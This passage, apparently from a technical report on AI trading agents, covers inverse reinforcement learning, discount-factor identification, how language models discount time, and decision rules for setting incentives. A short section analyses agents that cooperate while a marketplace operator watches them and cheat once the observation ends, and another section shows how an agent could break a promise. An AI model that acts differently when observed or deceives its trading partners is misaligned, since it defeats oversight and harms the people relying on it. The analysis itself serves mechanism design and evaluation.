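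### Several equilibria and agents that expect to be studied

Inferred payoffs are also less useful for prediction when a game has several equilibria. In the extreme case, described by Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, every outcome pays zero and any behaviour is an equilibrium, so zero payoffs fit any data. Analysts avoid this by restricting the payoffs they consider. Goktas and colleagues' algorithm looks for payoffs together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observed play on average, though not necessarily the equilibrium that produced it. They used it to predict Spanish electricity prices and did better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. But good forecasts under existing conditions don't show that the inferred payoffs are right, and a designer needs the right payoffs to predict what happens after a breach of trust.

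Quantal response equilibria aren't always unique for given rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis state that they are. Suppose two trading agents with δ = 0.75 each choose once between grim trigger and always defecting, with T = 5 and β = 5. They choose grim trigger almost every time in one equilibrium and about 0.8% of the time in another. An analyst can still infer payoffs from whichever equilibrium the agents are in, because the formula uses the observed frequencies of their choices. But the inferred payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach after a change of model or partner.

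All these methods also assume that being studied doesn't change what the agents do. Consider a marketplace operator who watches new agents for n weeks and then charges those that cheated just enough to remove their gain. An agent whose partner always cooperates gains 2 in every week it cheats. It can cheat during the n weeks and gain nothing afterwards, or behave well for n weeks and cheat from then on. Waiting is worth more if

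δⁿ > 1/2

At δ = 0.9, seven weeks of observation are enough to make waiting until it ends to defect unattractive, but at δ = 0.998 the operator would have to watch for 347 weeks, almost seven years. Patient agents have the most to gain from honest cooperation, but they also lose the least by hiding a temptation to defect. The operator could leave the end date unannounced or never stop observing, but would then have to account for agents behaving well partly because they are being watched.

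## Measuring an agent's discount factor

Every estimate of T from behaviour depends on the δ that the analyst assumes, and behaviour alone rarely reveals δ. Suppose an agent takes 1 now instead of waiting two steps for a later reward. It may be impatient, or it may not value the later reward much. If it values that reward at 3, waiting is worth 3δ², so its δ must be below about 0.58. If its δ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.81 times the value of the later reward, so it must value that reward at less than about 1.23.

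The two explanations predict different behavior when conditions change. If the reward moves one step closer, an agent with δ = 0.55 that values it at 3 will wait, since waiting is now worth 1.65, while an agent with δ = 0.9 that values it at 1.1 will still take the 1, since waiting is worth only 0.99. Similarly, if a trading agent ships bad goods when R = 3 and P = 1, it could have δ = 0.45 and T = 5, or δ = 0.9 and T = 22.

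### Different rewards, same behaviour

Potential shaping is a way of changing an agent's reward without changing what it does. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as a tool for speeding up training. It starts from a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in. Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, its reward changes to

new reward = old reward + δΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

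Suppose Φ is 10 in one state and zero elsewhere, and the added reward is calculated with δ = 0.9. The agent gains 9 when it enters the state and loses 10 when it leaves one step later. An agent whose own discount factor is 0.9 discounts that loss to exactly 9, so the added reward gives it no reason to enter the state or avoid it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 discounts the loss to 9.5 and would rather avoid the state, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 discounts it to 8 and would seek the state out.

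The same thing happens over a whole course of play. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to its discounted total are

[δΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + δ[δΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + δ²[δΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each loan cancels against its repayment, and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't affect the state it starts in, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and the best plan stays the best. If the agent discounts with some other factor δ′, the loans no longer cancel, and the additions come to

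−Φ(s₀) + (δ−δ′) × [Φ(s₁) + δ′Φ(s₂) + δ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second term depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change the agent's choice. For a given Φ, the term is small if δ′ is close to δ, but Φ has no upper limit, so the term can be large however small the difference between the two factors.

A three-state environment that Skalse and Abate use to explain their results is enough to show this. The agent can go directly from the start to the end or take a longer route through a middle state. The figures here use Φ = −200 in the middle state and Φ = 0 in the other two, with δ = 0.9 in the shaping formula.

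| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 | 1 |
| Long route, first step | 0 | −180 |
| Long route, second step | 3 | 203 |
| Value of the long route at δ = 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Value of the long route at δ = 0.89 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

At δ = 0.9, the long route is worth 2.7 under either reward, and the agent takes it. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes would make them equally often under both rewards, because the long route is worth 1.7 more than the direct one in each case. At δ = 0.89, the long route is still worth more under the original reward, but the direct route is worth more under the shaped reward.

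### What a wrong discount factor does to the inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's behaviour follows from its reward function. Under all the usual models, potential shaping with the agent's own δ leaves behaviour unchanged, so if one reward function explains the observed behaviour, every version of it shaped this way does too.

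This does no harm if the analyst knows δ, because all the versions then make the same behaviour optimal. But suppose the analyst assumes 0.9 when the agent's δ is really 0.89. When the agent takes the long route, the analyst can't tell which column of the table is right, since both explain the choice at 0.9. If the analyst picks the shaped reward and gives it to another agent with a δ of 0.89, that agent takes the direct route. Using 0.9 for everything afterwards would not help, because the observed agent's real reward could be any version shaped with 0.89, and those versions make different behaviour optimal at 0.9.

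*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) turned this argument into a theorem. If potential shaping doesn't affect behaviour under a model, an analyst who uses that model with the wrong discount factor has no guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies (rules for what to do in each state) as the true one. The theorem requires only that the agent's actions affect which state comes next in at least one state. Any difference in the best policies, however slight, counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would presumably produce a reward that leads to nearly the right behaviour, but they left that case for later work.

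Their next paper disproved the guess, at least for the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the agent's choices. Their measure, called a STARC distance, has three steps:

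1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that can't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two.

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, an agent that optimises one reward can't lose much of the other. In the example, the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders at δ = 0.89, so their distance is 1.

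If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the theorem rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 very large and say that rewards this far apart are nearly orthogonal, which roughly means unrelated. By their own formula, though, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. Either way, the inferred reward may be a poor guide to the true one.

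A wrong value for β, the precision of the agent's choices, is much less serious. Skalse and Abate note that the analyst still recovers the correct ranking of policies, because a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. This uniform scaling doesn't apply to the estimate from the trading agent's three bad shipments, which took R and P from the accounts. With those two payoffs fixed, the error in β could change only T, so halving β lowered T from about 5 to 3.6.

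The analyst also has to be right about how the environment responds. Skalse and Abate show in a second theorem that any error in the assumed probabilities of moving from one state to another has the same effect as an error in δ. For a trading agent, those probabilities include how often its partner punishes a bad shipment.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem depends on extreme rewards. For an error of 0.01 to reverse the agent's choice, the example needed rewards of −180 for the first step and 203 for the second, where the real rewards were 0 and 3. An analyst who knew that every reward lies between −10 and 10 could rule out the shaped version. Within that range, shaping adds at most about 0.11 to the change in the long route's value when δ falls from 0.9 to 0.89. A large error in δ could still reverse the choice within that range, since at δ = 0.5 a Φ of −1.25 is enough to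 make the two routes equally good.

The payoffs of a repeated game are even more restricted. If the trading agent's reward depends only on what the two agents do this week, an analyst can't shape it with a Φ that depends on last week's shipments, because the shaped reward would depend on them too. Each assumed δ then allows only one T, and an error in δ produces a limited error in T, as it did for the agent with three bad shipments. Skalse and Abate give a more extreme example, in which the reward is zero except on a single move between states. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so assuming the wrong one does no harm.

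These restrictions help only if they are true. For example, if a designer makes the weight on the partner's payoff depend on how the partner behaved last week, the agent's reward depends on the past, and an analyst who assumed otherwise would misinterpret the agent's behavior.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the typical case is milder than the worst one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a study by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. The same review gives reason to doubt that δ and the reward can be learned together from one record of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a method that looks for the simplest joint explanation of an agent's reward and its way of choosing will always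 admit degenerate solutions. It might, for instance, conclude that the agent wants whatever it happens to do.

### Observing the agent under different conditions

The analyst can learn more by watching the agent under more than one discount factor or in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first count how much of the reward function a single set of observations leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The action frequencies supply only n(k−1), because they add up to one in each state, so n numbers remain undetermined, one for each state. For example, a trading agent that remembers only last week has four states and two actions. If its reward may depend on last week, the reward function consists of eight numbers, but the agent's behaviour supplies only four.

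Cao and colleagues then prove that the analyst can recover the reward up to a constant from an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors, as long as the reward is the same under both. They assume that the agent chooses noisily and that the analyst knows both the form of the noise and the two discount factors.

The three-state example shows how the second factor helps. Let the agent's mistakes show that the long route is better by 1.7 at δ = 0.9 and by 0.5 at δ = 0.5. The advantage consists of a part that comes immediately and a part that comes one step later, and only the later part changes with δ. It must therefore be

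(1.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 3

The immediate part is 1.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −1, so the agent gives up 1 by not going directly. The shaped reward (−180 and 203) is no longer possible. At δ = 0.5, it would make the long route worse by 79.5, so the agent would never take it.

If the analyst is wrong about one of the discount factors, the calculation still gives an answer, but that answer can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the agent's lower δ is 0.5 but the analyst believes it is 0.6. The analyst then calculates the later reward as 1.2/0.3 = 4 instead of 3, and the immediate part as −1.9 instead of −1. An agent with δ = 0.4 would take the long route, since −1 + 0.4 × 3 is positive, but the analyst would predict the direct one, since −1.9 + 0.4 × 4 is negative.

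The obvious way to vary an AI agent's δ is to change the continuation probability. If the agent is also impatient, an analyst who ignores this will underestimate the later reward. For example, if the agent multiplies rewards one step away by a further 0.9, the analyst will estimate a later reward of 3 as 2.7.

Cao and colleagues also show that the analyst can use sufficiently different environments instead of different discount factors, but their method again assumes a known δ. If the analyst can move the same reward to several delays, they can measure δ itself. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 values an immediate reward at 3. It values the same reward at 2.7 when it is one step away, 2.43 at two steps and 2.187 at three. The value falls by 0.27 and then by 0.243, and the second fall divided by the first is 0.9, which is δ. This works for any size of reward, because the size cancels. If the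 analyst infers the values from how often the agent makes mistakes, β cancels as well.

Three delays would therefore resolve the uncertainty about the agent that took 1 now. This works only if the agent believes that the reward is the same at each delay and will arrive. If it suspects that late rewards sometimes don't arrive, the ratio measures its patience and its suspicion together.

### Several agents with the same reward

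*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who pursue the same reward but have different discount factors, all unknown to the analyst. One example is an intensive care unit where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others. The analyst has to find a single reward function and a separate δ for each expert.

Simply extending an existing method can fail here because it may give two experts the same δ. Two optimal agents with the same reward and δ would have no reason to behave differently, so that result can't explain the differences the analyst observed. Yao and colleagues therefore look for solutions that keep the experts' policies distinguishable.

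Their proposition on wrong discount factors describes what happens if the analyst fixes the factors arbitrarily. There may be no reward function that reproduces all the experts' behaviour, in which case the analyst at least learns that the factors are wrong. If one does, and the observations determine the reward as fully as possible, it is the only one that fits, apart from a constant, but it may still be false. This happened to the analyst who mistook 0.5 for 0.6 and found a unique reward function that fitted the behaviour perfectly but was wrong.

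More experts make the first outcome more likely if the environment is rich enough for each expert to add more equations than unknowns. The three-state example is not rich enough, because a third expert there adds one equation and one unknown δ. Yao and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, the experts had to trade off the size of a reward against the probability of getting it. In the second, a small reward lay nearby and a large one far away, and in the third, the way to a large reward led along a cliff. They tried every combination of discount factors for three experts, in steps of 0.01, and in each environment only the true combination fitted.

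With two experts, every pair of discount factors tested in the first environment fitted, each with its own reward function. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors on new tasks. An analyst with only two experts could therefore find a perfect fit and still have little reason to trust it.

The test with three experts used the experts' exact policies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice their algorithm accepts a wider set of solutions, because it matches behaviour only to within a tolerance. The learned discount factors were also less accurate than the learned rewards. In the first environment, one algorithm estimated the three experts' discount factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates were in the right order but did not match the true values, although the reward function it learned carried over well to new tasks.

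The right order would show a designer which of several agents is the most patient, but not whether the middle agent's discount factor reaches a δ* of 0.5. To use the method on trading agents, the designer would also need agents with the same reward and different horizons. Copies of one language model with different stated continuation probabilities might not meet this need, because the models that Zheng and colleagues tested hardly reacted to those probabilities, and copies that all behave the same way amount to a single expert.

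### When discounting is not exponential

All these methods assume exponential discounting, where each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same δ. Research on people and other animals often finds that hyperbolic discounting fits better. A reward t steps away then has the weight

1/(1+kt)

where k measures impatience. A higher k means that the agent discounts more steeply, and at a delay of 1/k steps a reward has lost half its value. With k = 1, the weights at delays of zero, one, two and three steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first step of delay halves the value, while the third takes off only a quarter of what is left.

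An agent that discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, can change its mind without learning anything new. Only exponential discounting rules this out. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent would rather go home.

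A trading agent's preference could reverse in the same way. Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones, k is 1 per week, and the partner punishes a bad shipment by defecting for two weeks. Cheating this week gains 2 and loses 2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.67, so the agent prefers to cheat. Cheating next week, valued today, gains 2 × 1/2 = 1 and loses 2 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 1.17, so the agent prefers not to. If the partner asks about next week's shipment, the agent can sincerely promise good products and then send bad ones when the week arrives.

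Such an agent's behavior depends on how it deals with its own reversals. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types. A resolute agent sticks to the plan it made at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and assumes it will follow that plan, so it buys the membership and never goes. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership. An analyst therefore has to know the agent's type as well as its k.

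Even an analyst who knows both may not learn enough about the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naïve and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping. This ambiguity becomes harmful when someone uses the inferred reward with a different kind of discounting. If the new discount function weights the first step of delay differently, then in nearly every environment some rewards fit the observed behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour under the new function. If only the later weights differ, the same can happen in some environments.

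A firm could easily infer its preferences from the conduct of its human traders, who discount hyperbolically, and then train an agent on the inferred reward with a fixed γ. Even if the firm knew exactly how the traders discount, the agent might not learn the policy the firm wants. Skalse and Abate analyze environments that end after a limited number of steps, and they leave open what happens if the analyst assumes the wrong discount function for the observed agent.

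That limit on the number of steps matters for repeated games. In a game that is certain never to end, the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+k) + 1/(1+2k) + … add up to infinity for every k, so permanent punishment would outweigh any gain from cheating, however impatient the agent was. A chance that the game stops makes the sum finite. There is therefore no fixed conversion from k to δ, so a designer has to add up the weights for the particular punishment and continuation probability.

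The test with several delays can show which kind of discounting an agent uses. With exponential discounting, the ratio of each fall in value to the previous one is constant. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, a reward of 3 is worth 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6 at delays of one to four steps. The value falls by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, so the ratios are 0.5 and 0.6, and four delays are enough to distinguish this agent from an exponential one.

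### Asking language models to choose

A designer can ask a language model to choose between, for example, 100 euros today and 120 in a month, instead of inferring its discount factor from behaviour. Stating the amounts removes the main confound, as long as the model values money in proportion to the amount. If the model is indifferent between 100 today and 120 in 30 days, then 100 = 120/(1+30k), and the discount rate k is about 0.0067 per day.

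*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, includes a choice task about patience. A questionnaire study from June 2026 fitted a discount rate k of between 0.0016 and 0.0025 for models in their default mode, compared with 0.013 for human controls. If these rates are per day, the usual unit, a reward loses half its value after 400 to 625 days for the models and after 77 days for the people. For the models, 100 euros today would then be worth the same as 158 to 191 euros in a year. That is patient by human standards, but less patient than a firm that discounts at 10% a year, which would accept 110 euros.

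A fitted k can make a model's choices look consistent when they aren't, because fitting software returns a value even for contradictory answers. Suppose a model prefers 110 euros in 30 days to 100 today, which implies a k below 0.0033, and also prefers 100 today to 115 in 30 days, which implies a k above 0.005. No k explains both choices, yet the software will return a value in between. This is a concern because most of the models in *Sparks of Rationality* did not discount in any normal pattern. Before using the fitted k, the designer should check how many of the model's choices it correctly predicts.

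The answers also depend on the prompt. Research from 2025 found that a model's time preference can be steered, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's discounting was not stable across contexts. A k measured in default mode may therefore not apply to an agent instructed to build long-term relationships or to hit this quarter's targets. The designer would have to ask the questions with the same instructions the agent will have when it trades.

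### From patience about money to patience in a game

Even a stable and orderly k may say little about repeated games. In a weekly trade, a k of 0.0025 per day gives next week a weight of about 0.98, and the human value of 0.013 gives it about 0.92. Both are far above the trading agents' threshold of 0.5. How long the relationship will last makes a much greater difference, as the highest T at which an agent should stay honest towards a grim trigger partner shows (with R = 3 and P = 1):

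| Continuation probability | k = 0.0025 | k = 0.013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Replacing a model's patience with a person's lowers the limit by at most 1.0, while reducing the continuation probability from 0.75 to 0.5 lowers it by about 3 or 4. To predict how an agent will play, the designer needs to know whether it takes the continuation probability into account, and questions about money on fixed dates don't test that.

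There are other reasons to expect a model's patience to differ between money questions and games. A model can answer a question about money by recalling financial advice about interest, but not reason that way when it decides whether to cheat. Games also count time in rounds, and a model may not treat a round as a week. Even Fréchette and Yuksel's human subjects didn't carry their patience over from one setting to another, so it would be surprising if language models did so reliably.

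A designer could test whether an agent's patience on a questionnaire carries over to a repeated game by measuring both in the same agent. The questionnaire should use the units of the game, for example 3 points in this round or 4 points three rounds later, with at least four different delays. In the game, the agent should play against a programmed partner that uses grim trigger. The designer should tell the agent this in the prompt, because otherwise it might defect out of doubt about the partner. The designer then raises T until the agent starts to defect. With R = 3 and P = 1, an agent that starts to defect at a T of about 7.7 would have an implied δ of 0.7. If patience carries over, the implied δ should match the discount factor from the questionnaire multiplied by the game's continuation probability.

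One agent's two measures could match by luck, so the designer should also test whether an instruction changes both. An instruction that makes the agent less patient in the questionnaire should also make it cheat at a lower T. If the instruction changes the answers but not the play, the questionnaire is no use for predicting cooperation, however consistent the answers are.

The test must also include a partner that never retaliates. Cheating that partner earns more at any δ, so an agent that still cooperates has some reason other than patience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cooperated even when there was no chance of another round, would probably have failed this check. In such a model, a high switching point would reflect a habit of cooperating or concern for the partner, and interpreting it as a high δ would repeat the confusion between patience and payoffs that the questionnaire was meant to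 avoid. The designer would also have to repeat the test in several formats to separate the effect of T from that of the format.

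## Choosing an objective when the unknowns cannot be resolved

Tests and trading records narrow the possible payoffs and discount factors, but a designer will usually still have a range for each when the agents have to start trading. The objective the designer should choose then depends on a decision rule as well as the evidence.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose a marketplace operator sets the rewards of both trading agents. R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. T is either 4 or 5.5, and both agents have the same δ, either 0.4 or 0.9. Cooperation earns the operator 2 more per round than mutual defection. The operator can charge agents x for defecting, but the inspections needed to enforce the charge cost x per round.

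Without a charge, cooperation fails only if T is 5.5 and δ is 0.4. A charge of 0.7 is just enough to make cooperation an equilibrium in that case. A smaller charge would cost money without changing the outcome, and a larger one would cost more for the same result, so the only options worth comparing are no charge and a charge of 0.7. The table gives the operator's gain per round, assuming the agents cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium.

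| | T = 4, δ = 0.4 | T = 4, δ = 0.9 | T = 5.5, δ = 0.4 | T = 5.5, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Charge of 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

An operator who thinks the four cases equally likely and maximises expected value imposes no charge, because that earns 1.5 on average, against 1.3 with the charge. An operator who chooses by the worst case compares the lowest number in each row and imposes the charge, because that earns at least 1.3, against 0 without it. Under minimax regret, the operator compares each number with the best one in its column and also imposes the charge, because the largest shortfall is 0.7 with it and 1.3 without it.

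The three rules are closer than they look. If the bad case has probability p, the operator earns 2(1−p) on average without a charge and 2−x with one, so the charge is worthwhile when

p > x/2

For a charge of 0.7, that means a probability above 0.35. Minimax regret favours any charge below 1, as expected value would if p were one half. Worst-case choice favours any charge below 2, as expected value would if the bad case were certain. If the higher T were 7 instead of 5.5, the charge would have to be 1.6. A worst-case operator would still choose it, to secure 0.4 a round, but an operator minimising regret would not.

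An operator with many pairs of agents can reduce its regret by charging only some of the pairs. If it charges a random 65% of them, its average shortfall is 0.455 a round in every case.

### What each rule needs from the operator

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, which a vague belief does not supply. Suppose the operator thinks T and δ are each equally likely to be high or low. If they are independent, the bad case, a high T with a low δ, has probability 0.25. But firms short of cash may both gain more from cheating and care less about next month. If the correlation between a high T and a low δ exceeds 0.4, the bad case has probability above 0.35 and the operator should charge, even though its separate beliefs about T and δ haven't changed.

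"Equally likely" is also ambiguous when δ can take any value from 0.4 to 0.9. With T at 5.5, cooperation without a charge fails if δ is below 0.556. The chance of this is 0.31 if all values of δ are equally likely, but 0.07 if δ is a continuation probability and all expected lengths from 1.67 to 10 rounds are equally likely.

The other two rules need no probabilities, but they depend heavily on which cases the operator considers. Under worst-case choice, adding a T of 7 to the list raises the charge to 1.6, however unlikely that value is. Minimax regret also depends on the list of options. Suppose the operator could also double the volume of trade without a charge, which would earn 3 if the agents cooperate and lose 2 if they don't. The maximum regret is now 1.7 for the charge of 0.7 and 1.3 for no charge, so the operator switches to no charge, even though it rejects doubling the trade, which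 has a maximum regret of 3.3.

An assumption about the agents can affect the choice of objective as much as the decision rule does. At T = 4 and δ = 0.4 cooperation is an equilibrium, but the basin of always defecting is 0.75, far above the 0.2 or so that Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners needed to cooperate. If the trading agents also needed a basin that small, cooperation without a charge would fail in two of the four cases and earn 1 on average. A charge of about 0.91 would reduce the basin to about 0.2 or less in all four cases and earn 1.09 on average. The operator would then impose the charge under all three rules.

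### Keeping every reward that fits the evidence

The operator started from four cases, but evidence from behaviour usually leaves far more possible. Most methods pick one reward function that fits the evidence and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the option with the best worst-case result across them.

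The framework has two inputs, the evidence and the purpose. Each piece of evidence becomes a condition on the unknown reward. If an expert behaves almost optimally, for example, that behaviour must come within a stated amount of the best possible under the reward. If a person prefers one course of action to another, the reward must rank them in that order. The purpose comes with a loss, which measures how badly each choice would turn out under each reward. The designer then makes the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that satisfy every condition.

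The designer can also guarantee that the loss will be no larger than this maximum. If the maximum is too high for the purpose, the designer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

When the purpose is to choose a policy, the loss is the shortfall from the best policy, so the method amounts to minimax regret. When the purpose is to estimate a number, the method gives the midpoint of the possible values. If T lies between 4 and 5.5, the estimate is 4.75 and the error is at most 0.75, while an arbitrary value from the range could be wrong by 1.5. But the midpoint is a poor basis for a defection charge, because at δ = 0.4 it implies a charge of 0.25, which is too small to deter defection if T is 5.5. The purpose therefore has to be an input to the method, since an estimate that is robust for one purpose can be useless for another.

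Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for one purpose: estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It has three steps:

1. Estimate from recorded runs how often each policy takes each action in each situation. For the expert demonstrations, also explore the environment to learn how it responds.
2. Find the smallest and the largest difference between the two policies that any reward in the set allows. The algorithm alternates small changes to a candidate reward with changes to the penalties for breaking the conditions.
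3. Report the midpoint as the estimate and half the distance between the extremes as the worst-case error.

With high probability, the estimate's error is at most the unavoidable worst-case error plus a margin the designer chooses. Halving the margin takes about four times as much data. The guarantee requires that some reward satisfies all the conditions with room to spare, and the less room there is, the more data the algorithm needs.

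In a small illustrative test, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so Rob-ReL reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have given an answer wrong by about 1.64. The range includes zero, so even the robust answer does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The test used exact policies and environments, so it does not show how well the algorithm performs with limited data.

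This framework adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, so it doesn't account for an unknown δ. For a fixed δ, the condition for honest trade is linear in the payoffs and easy to handle. If δ is also unknown, the condition contains products of unknowns, and the efficient search in step 2 no longer applies directly. A designer could instead repeat the calculation for each plausible δ and keep the most extreme results.

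### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also be unsure what to want. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and test it in those situations. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent therefore treats the written reward only as evidence about the intended one.

The link between the two is an assumption about designers. If the intended reward is r, the probability that the designer writes some other reward grows with

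exp(β × value, under r, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test situations)

where β measures how good designers are at this. Bayes' rule then gives the agent a probability for each possible intended reward. In situations like the test ones these rewards mostly agree. Where they disagree, the agent can plan cautiously and avoid outcomes that some plausible intention would count as terrible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main illustration, the designer's test maps contain no lava, so the written reward is no guide to it, and the cautious agent goes round.

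Suppose a designer sets a defection charge of 0.7 after testing agents with δ = 0.4 in markets where T is at most 5.5. The designer might object to cheating however profitable it is, or might tolerate it for a large enough profit. The charge is consistent with both intentions because it produces honest trade in every test. In a new market where T is 7, an agent that took the charge literally would have a reason to cheat. An agent that treated it as evidence of the designer's intention would still consider the stricter intention possible, and would stay honest if it planned cautiously.

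Robust reward learning uses a set of rewards without assigning them probabilities. Inverse reward design requires a prior and a value for β, but the agent can use them to distinguish likely intentions from unlikely ones. This method helps only with uncertainty about the designer's aims. The agent cannot infer from anything the designer wrote how much a bad shipment earns in the new market or how long the partner will stay.

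### Steering agents with an unknown learning rule

The designer does not have to settle everything before the first trade. If the agents keep learning, their responses to one incentive are evidence about how they will respond to the next. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator who knows the game and its payoffs but not how the agents learn.

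The mediator has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and a simulator for each. Each rule determines an agent's next policy from its current policy and current reward alone. The mediator can add payments to the agents' rewards but cannot reduce them. It interacts with the real agents only once, for a fixed number of steps, and cannot reset them after a mistake.

Huang and colleagues therefore train the whole steering strategy in simulation beforehand. The strategy sets each payment according to everything that has happened so far, so it already contains instructions for learning from the agents' reactions. Training maximises the average, over all rules on the list, of

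weight × (how good the final outcome is) − total payments

This average is an expected value with equal odds, but it can still give a worst-case guarantee. If some strategy can bring the agents close enough to the target under every rule, and the weight is large enough, the strategy with the best average also comes close under every rule. Likewise, with equal odds, the marketplace operator imposes the charge of 0.7 once cooperation is worth more than 2.8 a round instead of 2, because the expected loss from a one-in-four chance of losing cooperation is then greater than the cost of the inspections.

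When the list of possible rules is short, the mediator tracks the probability of each rule and bases its payments on these probabilities and the agents' current policies. Huang and colleagues tested this on two agents in a stag hunt. Each agent gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. The agents learned either slowly or about 40% faster. The table shows how often each strategy brought the agents within 0.01 of the target and how much it paid them.

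| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to the evidence | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator who planned for the worst case would use the strategy for slow learners and overpay fast ones by 2.6. The adaptive strategy avoids most of that overpayment, but it fails with slow learners 13% of the time. The guarantee applies to the exact best strategy, but training finds only an approximation.

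When the list of possible learning rules is long, tracking the probability of each one is impractical. Huang and colleagues' algorithm instead has the mediator spend the first steps on payments chosen to reveal the learning rule. The mediator then picks the most likely rule and steers as if it were certain. In their test, the mediator gained nothing unless all ten agents chose the same action. Some agents were greedy, meaning they learned more slowly when payments rose above a threshold, which prolonged the payments. Each agent could be one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Small payments did not reveal the types, because greedy agents behaved like ordinary ones below their thresholds. The algorithm identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. Its final results were close to those of a mediator who knew the types from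 the start.

Hunting together is an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so payments can stop once the agents cooperate. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation lasts only while the payments continue, as Baumann and colleagues found when they switched their planner off.

### Large populations with unknown payoffs

Widmer, Huang and He (2025) drop the assumption that the mediator knows the game in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*. They consider a mean-field game, which has a very large population of interchangeable agents, such as drivers in a city. The mediator doesn't know how the environment responds to actions or what rewards the agents earn. After each round it sees how the whole population behaved, along with one random agent's actions and a noisy record of that agent's rewards.

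The agents may use any learning method with no adaptive regret, meaning that over any long stretch of rounds, none of them does much worse on average than the best fixed policy for that stretch. The mediator uses an optimistic algorithm. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the data, picks the model and policy with the best predicted outcome, and pays the agents to move towards that policy. Either the outcome is as good as predicted or the new data rule the model out. The mediator switches to a new target policy only when its data on some situation have doubled, so that the agents have time to settle. It also makes deliberately low estimates of the agents' own rewards and designs its payments to cancel those rewards.

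Widmer and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best outcome goes to zero. For agents that follow a standard learning method, the total shortfall grows no faster than about the three-quarters power of the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds.

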